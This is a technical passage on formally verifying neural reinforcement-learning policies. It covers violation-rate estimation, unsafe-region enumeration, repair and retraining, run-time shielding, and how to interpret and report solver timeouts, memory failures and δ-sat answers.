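For property B, the rate is the triangle's share of the region, about 2.8%. This rate depends on the precondition. If the engineer had limited u to at most 0.6, the same triangle would make up 5.6% of the region, although the robot would be no more dangerous.

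Random sampling quickly estimates the violation rate when that rate is fairly large. With 10,000 uniform samples, an estimate of 2.8% has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But random sampling, like test episodes, can easily miss rare violations.

### Why exact counting is hard

A solver can answer SAT after finding one violating input, but computing the exact violation rate requires accounting for all of them. Within each linear piece of the network, the violating inputs form a polytope, a region with flat sides. An exact method has to find every polytope and add up the volumes. Marzari and colleagues report that the result is often so fragmented that it exhausts memory and is hard to interpret.

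Computing the rate exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in the class #P, including counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. Problems in #P require counting solutions, not just deciding whether one exists, as in NP.

An adapted version of the earlier 3-SAT networks shows the connection. Each input ranges from 0 to 1, and two ReLUs map the lower half of that range to 0 ("false") and the upper half to 1 ("true"), except in a thin strip around 0.5, where the output lies in between because ReLU networks are continuous. The rest of the network checks the clauses as before, and the forbidden behaviour in the query is that every clause is true.

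With n variables, each of the 2ⁿ assignments takes up almost exactly 1/2ⁿ of the volume. If the strips are thin enough,

number of solutions = 2ⁿ · violation rate, rounded to the nearest whole number

For the single clause "a or b or not c", seven of the eight assignments are solutions, so the violation rate is close to 7/8. A fast method for computing exact violation rates would therefore give a fast way to count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula.

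### Enumerating unsafe regions

Approximate methods divide the input region into boxes. ProVe, for example, computes bounds on the scores in each box and labels it safe, unsafe or undecided, then splits the undecided boxes until they reach a minimum size. For the robot, d − u is at least 0.2 for every input with d between 0.45 and 0.5 and u between 0.2 and 0.25, so that whole box is unsafe. The method produces a map of the violations and their total volume.

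Marzari and colleagues compare four enumeration methods. Each cell in the table gives the share of the unsafe region found, the approximation error and the running time. VCAS is a vertical collision avoidance system for aircraft.

| Task | Exact method | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 100%, 0%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 90.48%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
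| CartPole | – | 75.5%, 0%, 32.37 s | 76.47%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | – | 75.1%, 0%, 85.42 s | 76.51%, 0.5%, 12.2 s | 75.63%, 0.3%, 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | – | 78.7%, 0%, 656.47 s | 85.02%, 0.3%, 260.23 s | 90.08%, 0.3%, 66 s |

On VCAS, PREMAP was about 500 times as fast as the exact method but missed 9.2% of the unsafe region. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe were even faster because they give up soundness. ε-ProVe labels a box based on random samples, so it can mislabel one that contains a few exceptions. If 0.1% of a box violates the property, 1,000 random samples will miss the violations about 37% of the time.

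None of the three faster methods found the whole unsafe region, so the rest of the input space is not proved safe, even where the error is 0%. Proving it safe would require an outer bound, a region guaranteed to contain every unsafe input. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that compute such bounds but note that these methods still scale poorly to large policies.

### Volume and probability

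The violation rate weights every part of the region equally, but a robot doesn't visit every part equally often. If its readings were spread evenly over the square with d between 0.35 and 0.5 and u between 0.2 and 0.35, half of them would fall in the triangle of violations. If u never dropped below 0.4, none of them would. The violation rate for property B is 2.8% in both cases.

The ProVe paper by Corsi and colleagues calls the rate an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. This is not true in general, since half the robot's decisions in the square could be violations. The paper's evidence is that a CartPole policy rarely encountered the violating inputs over 10,000 episodes, which supports the claim only for that policy under those test conditions.

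Violation rates can still help compare policies. Corsi and colleagues trained six aircraft collision-avoidance networks with Rainbow, an extended form of deep Q-learning. All six reached the maximum reward, but their violation rates ranged from about 50% to 5% on two properties that forbid turning towards a nearby intruder. The estimated collision rate fell from 14.21% for the network with the highest violation rate to 0.72% for the one with the lowest. The researchers estimated collisions by comparing each network's actions with the correct ones in a dataset of dangerous situations, so these figures are not collision rates for ordinary flights.

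### Rejecting, repairing and retraining

The simplest response to a confirmed violation is to reject the policy and choose another. This worked for the Turtlebot, where two of the 780 policies passed every check. But in their work on shielding, Corsi and colleagues analysed hundreds of policies that performed almost perfectly in tests and found none that was safe over the whole input region.

Another option is to repair the network by changing its weights directly. For the robot, raising the constant in Q(wait) from 0.3 to 0.7 fixes property B, because Q(go) is at most 0.6 in that region. However, it breaks the earlier guarantee that the robot eventually drives while the obstacle is at least 0.2 away. At d = 0.3 and u = 0, go scores 0.6 and wait now scores 0.7, so the robot waits forever. Repair methods mostly target classifiers, and Corsi and colleagues consider them unsuitable for many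 reinforcement-learning policies.

Engineers can also retrain the policy, either by adding counterexamples to its training data, as Serrano and Warren did, or by starting new episodes near them. Reintrainer changes the reward as well, adding a penalty that grows the deeper a violating state lies inside the region where the action is forbidden. In Mountain Car, for example, the policy must not accelerate left when the car's position is between −0.6 and −0.4 and its velocity is between 0.03 and 0.07. A violation at −0.5, the middle of the position range, receives a larger penalty than one at −0.41, where a small change in position would make the same action acceptable. Reintrainer also gives more weight to inputs that strongly affect the network's output.

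Yang and colleagues tested Reintrainer on six control tasks, using DQN for two and DDPG, a method for continuous actions, for the other four. Its final policies satisfied the chosen property on all six. Policies from ordinary training and from Trainify, the earlier counterexample-based method, did so on only three, all with DDPG.

The additional checks slowed training from 197 to 878 seconds on Mountain Car and from 60 to 192 seconds on Cartpole. Ordinary DQN training on Cartpole never produced a violation, although the finished policy broke the rule. A penalty for violations has no effect if none occur, so Reintrainer added its own counterexamples to the training data.

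Yang's team tested the penalty scheme separately on the task of swinging a pendulum upright, training each version 20 times. The average reward was −144.8 with the full scheme, −153.7 with a fixed penalty and −146.5 with ordinary training. The full scheme did better than a fixed penalty, but its small lead over ordinary training could be due to chance.

However the network was retrained, the engineer has to verify it again and check every property, including those that held before. Running the new network on the old counterexample shows only whether that input still violates the property. Corsi and colleagues mapped the unsafe regions of a Jumping World policy every 20 episodes near the end of training. Over 60 episodes, the share of unsafe inputs fell from 0.052 to 0.004 in one grid cell and rose from 0.003 to 0.033 in another.

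### Correcting actions at run time

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any action that would break a requirement. It lets engineers use a policy with known violations, but checking every decision takes time. Verification-guided shielding, which Corsi and colleagues introduced in 2024, activates the shield only in regions where the policy has not been proved safe.

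The method begins with ε-ProVe, which divides the input space into apparently safe and unsafe boxes. Marabou then checks the apparently safe ones, and any box with a counterexample moves to the unsafe list. In the game Particle World, this list contained about 60,000 boxes on average, too many to search quickly at every step. A clustering algorithm therefore merges them into fewer, larger regions. These regions also contain some safe inputs, so the shield runs more often than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

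The earlier ProVe paper shows why the length of the list matters. Corsi and colleagues designed a simple robot arm controller that searches a list of unsafe boxes before each movement. The search took less than 0.01 seconds, about as long as one movement. They calculated that it would take 1.02 seconds with a violation rate of about 12%, which is too slow.

For the shielding experiments, Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 PPO policies on each of two tasks and kept the best five per task. In 100 random tests, the Particle World policies had no collisions, but verification found violations in all five. In another set of runs without a shield, collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%, and they fell to zero with the shield. The table compares running the shield at every step with running it only where needed. Slowdown is relative to the same policy without a shield.

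| Result | Particle World | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with the shield always on | 31.1–40.0 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Slowdown with verification-guided shielding | 13.1–21.5 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Share of decisions that used the shield | 28.6–44.5% | 1.3–61.7% |
| Time saved | 40.7–64.8% | 20.5–71.1% |
| Marabou check of the safe regions | Yes | No |

For robot navigation, the researchers skipped the Marabou step to save time. The guarantee for the unshielded regions there is only probabilistic, so the largest time saving in the table, 71.1%, has no formal proof. In Particle World, the Marabou step took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy.

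A shield needs a model of how actions change the environment, so an error in that model can invalidate the shield's protection. The shield's replacement action is safe according to the model but may not be the best one for the task. After retraining, the engineer has to compute a new map of safe regions before switching the shield off anywhere.

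## Timeouts, exhausted memory and other answers without a verdict

Some runs end before the solver has proved the property or found a counterexample. If the solver runs out of memory after six hours of checking a large Q-network, for example, the engineer still doesn't know whether the policy satisfies the property.

Even a complete solver such as Marabou can stop without a verdict, because completeness assumes enough time and memory, and every real run has limited amounts of both. When it runs out of either, it is no more useful for that query than an incomplete solver that stops without an answer. Its answers to other queries remain valid, because its soundness doesn't depend on those limits.

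### How a run can end without a verdict

| Outcome | What happened | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The solver reached the time limit | A longer limit or an easier query |
| Exhausted memory | The solver needed more memory than it was allowed | Fewer parallel processes, or settings that store less |
| "Unknown" | The solver gave up, or the tool uses this word for a timeout | Asking the solver for the reason |
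| Internal error | The solver crashed or ran into numerical trouble | Another version or another solver |
| Unsupported query | The solver can't read part of the network | Rewriting the network or using another solver |
| δ-sat | The constraints can all hold if they are loosened slightly | Running the network on the returned input |

An "unknown" result can have different causes. SMT-LIB has a command for reporting the cause, with standard replies for exhausted memory and for a method that cannot decide the formula. More time won't help in the second case. In the diffRL study, Zangooei and colleagues use "unknown" only for queries that reached a limit of 600 seconds, so more time might settle those.

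Pensieve's network splits its input into six groups and first processes each one separately. Marabou doesn't support this structure, so the researchers checked Pensieve with two other solvers.

When a solver runs out of memory, the operating system may stop it before it can print a message. A script that counts every run without a counterexample as UNSAT would then record the failure as a proof. The script should count a query as UNSAT only if the solver explicitly returned that answer.

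### The δ-sat answer

No algorithm can decide every formula with smooth functions such as sine. The solver dReal, which Serrano and Warren used for Lunar Lander, therefore works with a small tolerance δ that the engineer chooses. If dReal returns UNSAT, the exact constraints have no solution. If it returns δ-sat, the constraints have a solution when each is loosened by at most δ, but the exact constraints may have none.

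Suppose the robot must wait whenever d is at most 0.349 and u is at least 0.2. The property holds because, for these inputs, go scores at most 0.298 and wait scores at least 0.3. But with δ = 0.01, the solver may loosen the constraint go ≥ wait to go ≥ wait − 0.01 and return δ-sat with d = 0.349 and u = 0.2. Running the network on this input shows that the robot waits. With δ = 0.0001, even the loosened constraints have no solution, so the solver returns UNSAT.

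A smaller δ doesn't always help. If the region extends to d = 0.35, the two scores tie at the corner. The exact query go > wait is UNSAT, but the loosened query has a solution for every δ above zero, so the solver may never return UNSAT.

If the returned input violates the property when the engineer runs the network on it, the answer counts as SAT. Otherwise the query has no verdict, since a real violation may exist elsewhere in the region.

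Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, used dReal on a network that estimates which states a moving object can reach within a given time. The network was not a Q-network and had only 16 neurons, with sine activations. They wanted to prove that its error, measured by how far it departs from the equation that defines the exact solution, stays below a bound everywhere in the region. After each proof they tried a stricter bound:

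| Error bound | Result | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Proved | 1,367 s |
| 0.27 | Counterexample | 22 s |
| 0.27, after more training | Proved | 2,735 s |
| 0.243 | Proved | 5,537 s |
| 0.2187 | Counterexample | 237 s |

The slowest proof took about an hour and a half, and Solanki and colleagues note that dReal limits how large the network can be in practice.

### Whether a failed run hints at the answer

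With a ten-minute limit, all three proofs in the table would have timed out, but the solver would still have found both counterexamples. This could suggest that a timeout usually means the property holds, and there is some reason to expect that, since only a proof requires ruling out every case.

Zangooei and colleagues checked three properties of the sending-rate controller Aurora. In each, a tiny change in the measurements must not reverse the direction in which Aurora adjusts its rate. Over the full range of inputs, Marabou and α,β-CROWN timed out on all three properties, but Gurobi, using a mixed-integer encoding, found a violation of each.

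A failed attack also gives no verdict. The gradient attack on the Turtlebot policies failed on 919 of the 2,340 collision queries, but Marabou found that the property was violated in 705 of those.

The best evidence on memory failures comes from Isac and colleagues, who ran the same queries in their proof-minimisation experiments with versions of Marabou that stored different amounts of data. The limits were 5 hours and 16 GB for the aircraft queries, and 2.5 hours and 2 GB for the sentence-classifier queries.

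| Query set | Version of Marabou | SAT | UNSAT | Timeout | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (180 queries) | Keeps all lemmas | 41 | 82 | 0 | 57 |
| | Keeps all lemmas and extra records | 39 | 82 | 0 | 59 |
| | Deletes unused lemmas | 44 | 107 | 29 | 0 |
| | Also deletes lemmas the proof can do without | 44 | 104 | 21 | 11 |
| Sentence classifiers (1,080 queries) | Keeps all lemmas | 599 | 196 | 13 | 272 |
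| | Keeps all lemmas and extra records | 599 | 194 | 7 | 280 |
| | Deletes unused lemmas | 599 | 214 | 36 | 231 |
| | Also deletes lemmas the proof can do without | 599 | 219 | 54 | 208 |

Deleting unused lemmas removed all 57 memory failures on the aircraft queries. The solver instead returned 3 more counterexamples, 25 more proofs and 29 timeouts, so running out of memory had prevented both kinds of answer. In the second row, Marabou had slightly more data to store, and it found two fewer counterexamples and had two more memory failures. The networks and properties were the same, so a memory failure depends on the solver and its memory limit as well as on the policy.

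The sentence classifiers have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, but a quarter of the queries about them ran out of memory at first. Even a small network can exceed a 2 GB limit if the solver also has to store a proof. The most successful version had 64 fewer memory failures, 23 more proofs, 41 more timeouts and no additional counterexamples.

Most of the newly settled queries in both sets were UNSAT, but all three Aurora properties were violated. The more likely answer after a failed run depends on the solver and the queries, and a tendency across many queries doesn't determine the answer to any one of them.

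### How many Turtlebot policies can turn in circles

Undecided queries also affect estimates of how common a problem is. In the Turtlebot study, for example, Amir and colleagues report that many of the full-circle queries timed out. They also report that two of the study's 4,680 queries ended in internal errors and none ran out of memory.

The 260 Double DQN policies gave 520 full-circle queries, with 112 SAT, 138 UNSAT and 270 without a verdict. The published violation rate of 44.8% is 112 divided by the 250 decided queries. If none of the undecided queries hides a violation, the true rate is 112 out of 520, or 21.5%. If all of them do, it is 382 out of 520, or 73.5%. The ranges in the last column don't appear in the study but follow from its counts:

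| Training method | SAT | UNSAT | No verdict | Published rate | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 112 | 138 | 270 | 44.8% | 21.5–73.5% |
| Reinforce | 125 | 282 | 113 | 30.7% | 24.0–45.8% |
| PPO | 56 | 396 | 68 | 12.4% | 10.8–23.8% |

The only ranking the counts prove is that Reinforce has more violations than PPO, with at least 125 against at most 124. The range for Double DQN overlaps Reinforce's and, slightly, PPO's. The published rates make Double DQN look clearly worse than Reinforce, although Reinforce has more confirmed violations.

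The published rate would be a fair estimate if violations were as common among the undecided queries as among the decided ones. That assumption was far off for the sentence classifiers, where 75% of the queries decided at first were SAT, but the 23 more that a later version decided were all UNSAT.

Amir and colleagues also describe the 44.8% as a share of policies, although each policy has two queries. The totals imply only that between 56 (21.5%) and all 260 of the Double DQN policies can circle in at least one direction.

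The count of 21 cases in which more training broke a Double DQN policy's full-circle property is also a minimum. Identifying a case requires a proof that the property holds for one version of the policy and a counterexample for a later version, so a case is missed if either query times out.

### Splitting the region

An engineer can divide the inputs into smaller regions and run a query for each. Bounds are usually tighter in a smaller region, so even an incomplete method may succeed there.

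Take property B again, with the added condition that the uncertainty u is at least 0.8 times the distance d. The property then holds, but a tool that keeps only a separate interval for each input can't prove it over the whole region. It knows that d is at most 0.5 and u at least 0.2, so it allows d − u to reach 0.3 and Q(go) to reach 0.6. Dividing the range of d into four parts solves the problem:

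| Range of d | Lowest possible u | Highest possible d − u | Highest possible Q(go) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.38 to 0.45 | 0.304 | 0.146 | 0.292 |
| 0.45 to 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Q(wait) is at least 0.3 everywhere, so the robot waits in all four parts and the property holds. The proof is valid even though the tool is incomplete. If the last query had run out of memory instead, the property would remain unproved only for d between 0.45 and 0.5. The engineer could treat that range as unsafe and run a shield there.

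Splitting the input ranges increases the number of queries. Halving every range gives 4 regions for the two inputs of the robot, 512 for the nine inputs of the Turtlebot and about 34 million for the 25 inputs of Pensieve. It is usually better to split only the regions for which the solver returns no verdict.

A query can also be split by its forbidden outcomes. Isac and colleagues divided each robustness query about a digit classifier into nine, one for each wrong digit, turning 21 queries into 189. Their original version of Marabou proved 107 of the 189. But each of the 21 properties holds only if all nine of its queries are UNSAT, so the 107 proofs establish at most 11 properties.

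### Changing the solver or its settings

A longer time limit is the simplest remedy for a timeout, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs. If each additional one doubles the work, doubling the time limit allows for only one more.

If a query runs out of memory, the engineer can switch off proof production. This reduces Marabou's memory use, even on queries that turn out to be SAT, because the answer isn't known in advance and Marabou builds part of a proof for those too. However, UNSAT answers then come without a certificate. Deleting lemmas from the proof keeps the certificate but requires extra records. On queries about a wine classifier, where deletion shrank the proofs less than elsewhere, the simplest form of deletion raised memory failures from one to four.

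Computing tighter bounds first also helps. Before passing a query to Gurobi, Zangooei and colleagues used bounds to remove the integer variables of ReLUs that are always on or always off. For α,β-CROWN, they used the forbidden output behaviour to tighten the bounds inside the network and found that splitting on inputs worked better than splitting on ReLUs. These calculations take time, which is wasted on easy queries.

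Abstraction, which merges neurons as in the two-part certificates described earlier, gives the solver a smaller network to check. But a counterexample found in the smaller network may be spurious, in which case the engineer has to make that network more precise and run the query again.

Trying a second solver is often worthwhile. For about 60% of the queries that Zangooei and colleagues settled on the larger Pensieve network, one solver reached a verdict and the other timed out. The share was about 35% for the smaller network. On CMARS, the radio controller, only Gurobi settled every query about the networks with two hidden layers. With three hidden layers and 15 actions, however, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi.

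Combining solvers also requires checking their answers for contradictions. Zangooei and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN finished all the queries for one CMARS network but detected fewer violations than Marabou. Taken literally, this means the two solvers gave contradictory answers to at least one query. Running the network on Marabou's counterexample for that query would show which was right.

### Changing the network or the property

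Smaller networks are usually easier to verify, as the Turtlebot and Pensieve studies found, but the engineer has to train them and check that they still perform well. Pruning, which removes neurons or connections from a trained network, usually changes the policy too, so the robot has to run the pruned version for the verification result to apply to it.

*Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification* (2022) trains Q-networks for Atari games as binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, and checks some of their properties with a mixed-integer solver. The experiments include a binarised network with the same layers as the original Atari network and a larger one with two more convolutional layers. Binarisation simplifies the solver's task but may reduce performance.

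The share of undecided queries depends on more than network size. Zangooei and colleagues found that it varied substantially between versions of the same network saved at different points in training. If several versions perform equally well, the engineer can choose one that the solver can verify.

Narrowing the property makes the query easier, but the proof then covers fewer inputs. When Zangooei and colleagues limited each of Aurora's nine inputs to 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three properties. The narrower region covers about 4% of the full one (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04), and the violations Gurobi found lie outside it. A narrower property is useful if the controller stays within the verified region or has a safe fallback outside it.

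### What to report

For each property and network, published results should include the number of queries that ended in SAT, UNSAT, a timeout, exhausted memory or any other outcome. For the Double DQN circles, 112 of the 520 queries were SAT, 138 were UNSAT and 270 ended without a verdict. A violation rate should be reported with the range of values it could take if the undecided queries were resolved.

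Readers also need the time and memory limits, the hardware, and the solver's version and settings. Zangooei and colleagues, for example, report running version 2 of Marabou in parallel mode, giving Gurobi 28 threads and using a 2.4 GHz Intel Xeon processor. They mention no graphics processor, so some of α,β-CROWN's timeouts might not occur on other hardware.

An average running time should come with the number of queries it leaves out. For the sentence classifiers, Isac and colleagues report an average of 14.69 seconds with the original version of Marabou. That average covers the 748 queries that every version solved and leaves out the other 332, including all those that ran out of memory.

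The meaning of SAT and UNSAT also needs stating, because the ProVe paper and *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) both reverse them.

Publishing each query's result, along with the networks and query files, lets others rerun the undecided queries with a newer solver or more memory. Amir and colleagues did this for the Turtlebot, including the 270 undecided Double DQN queries.
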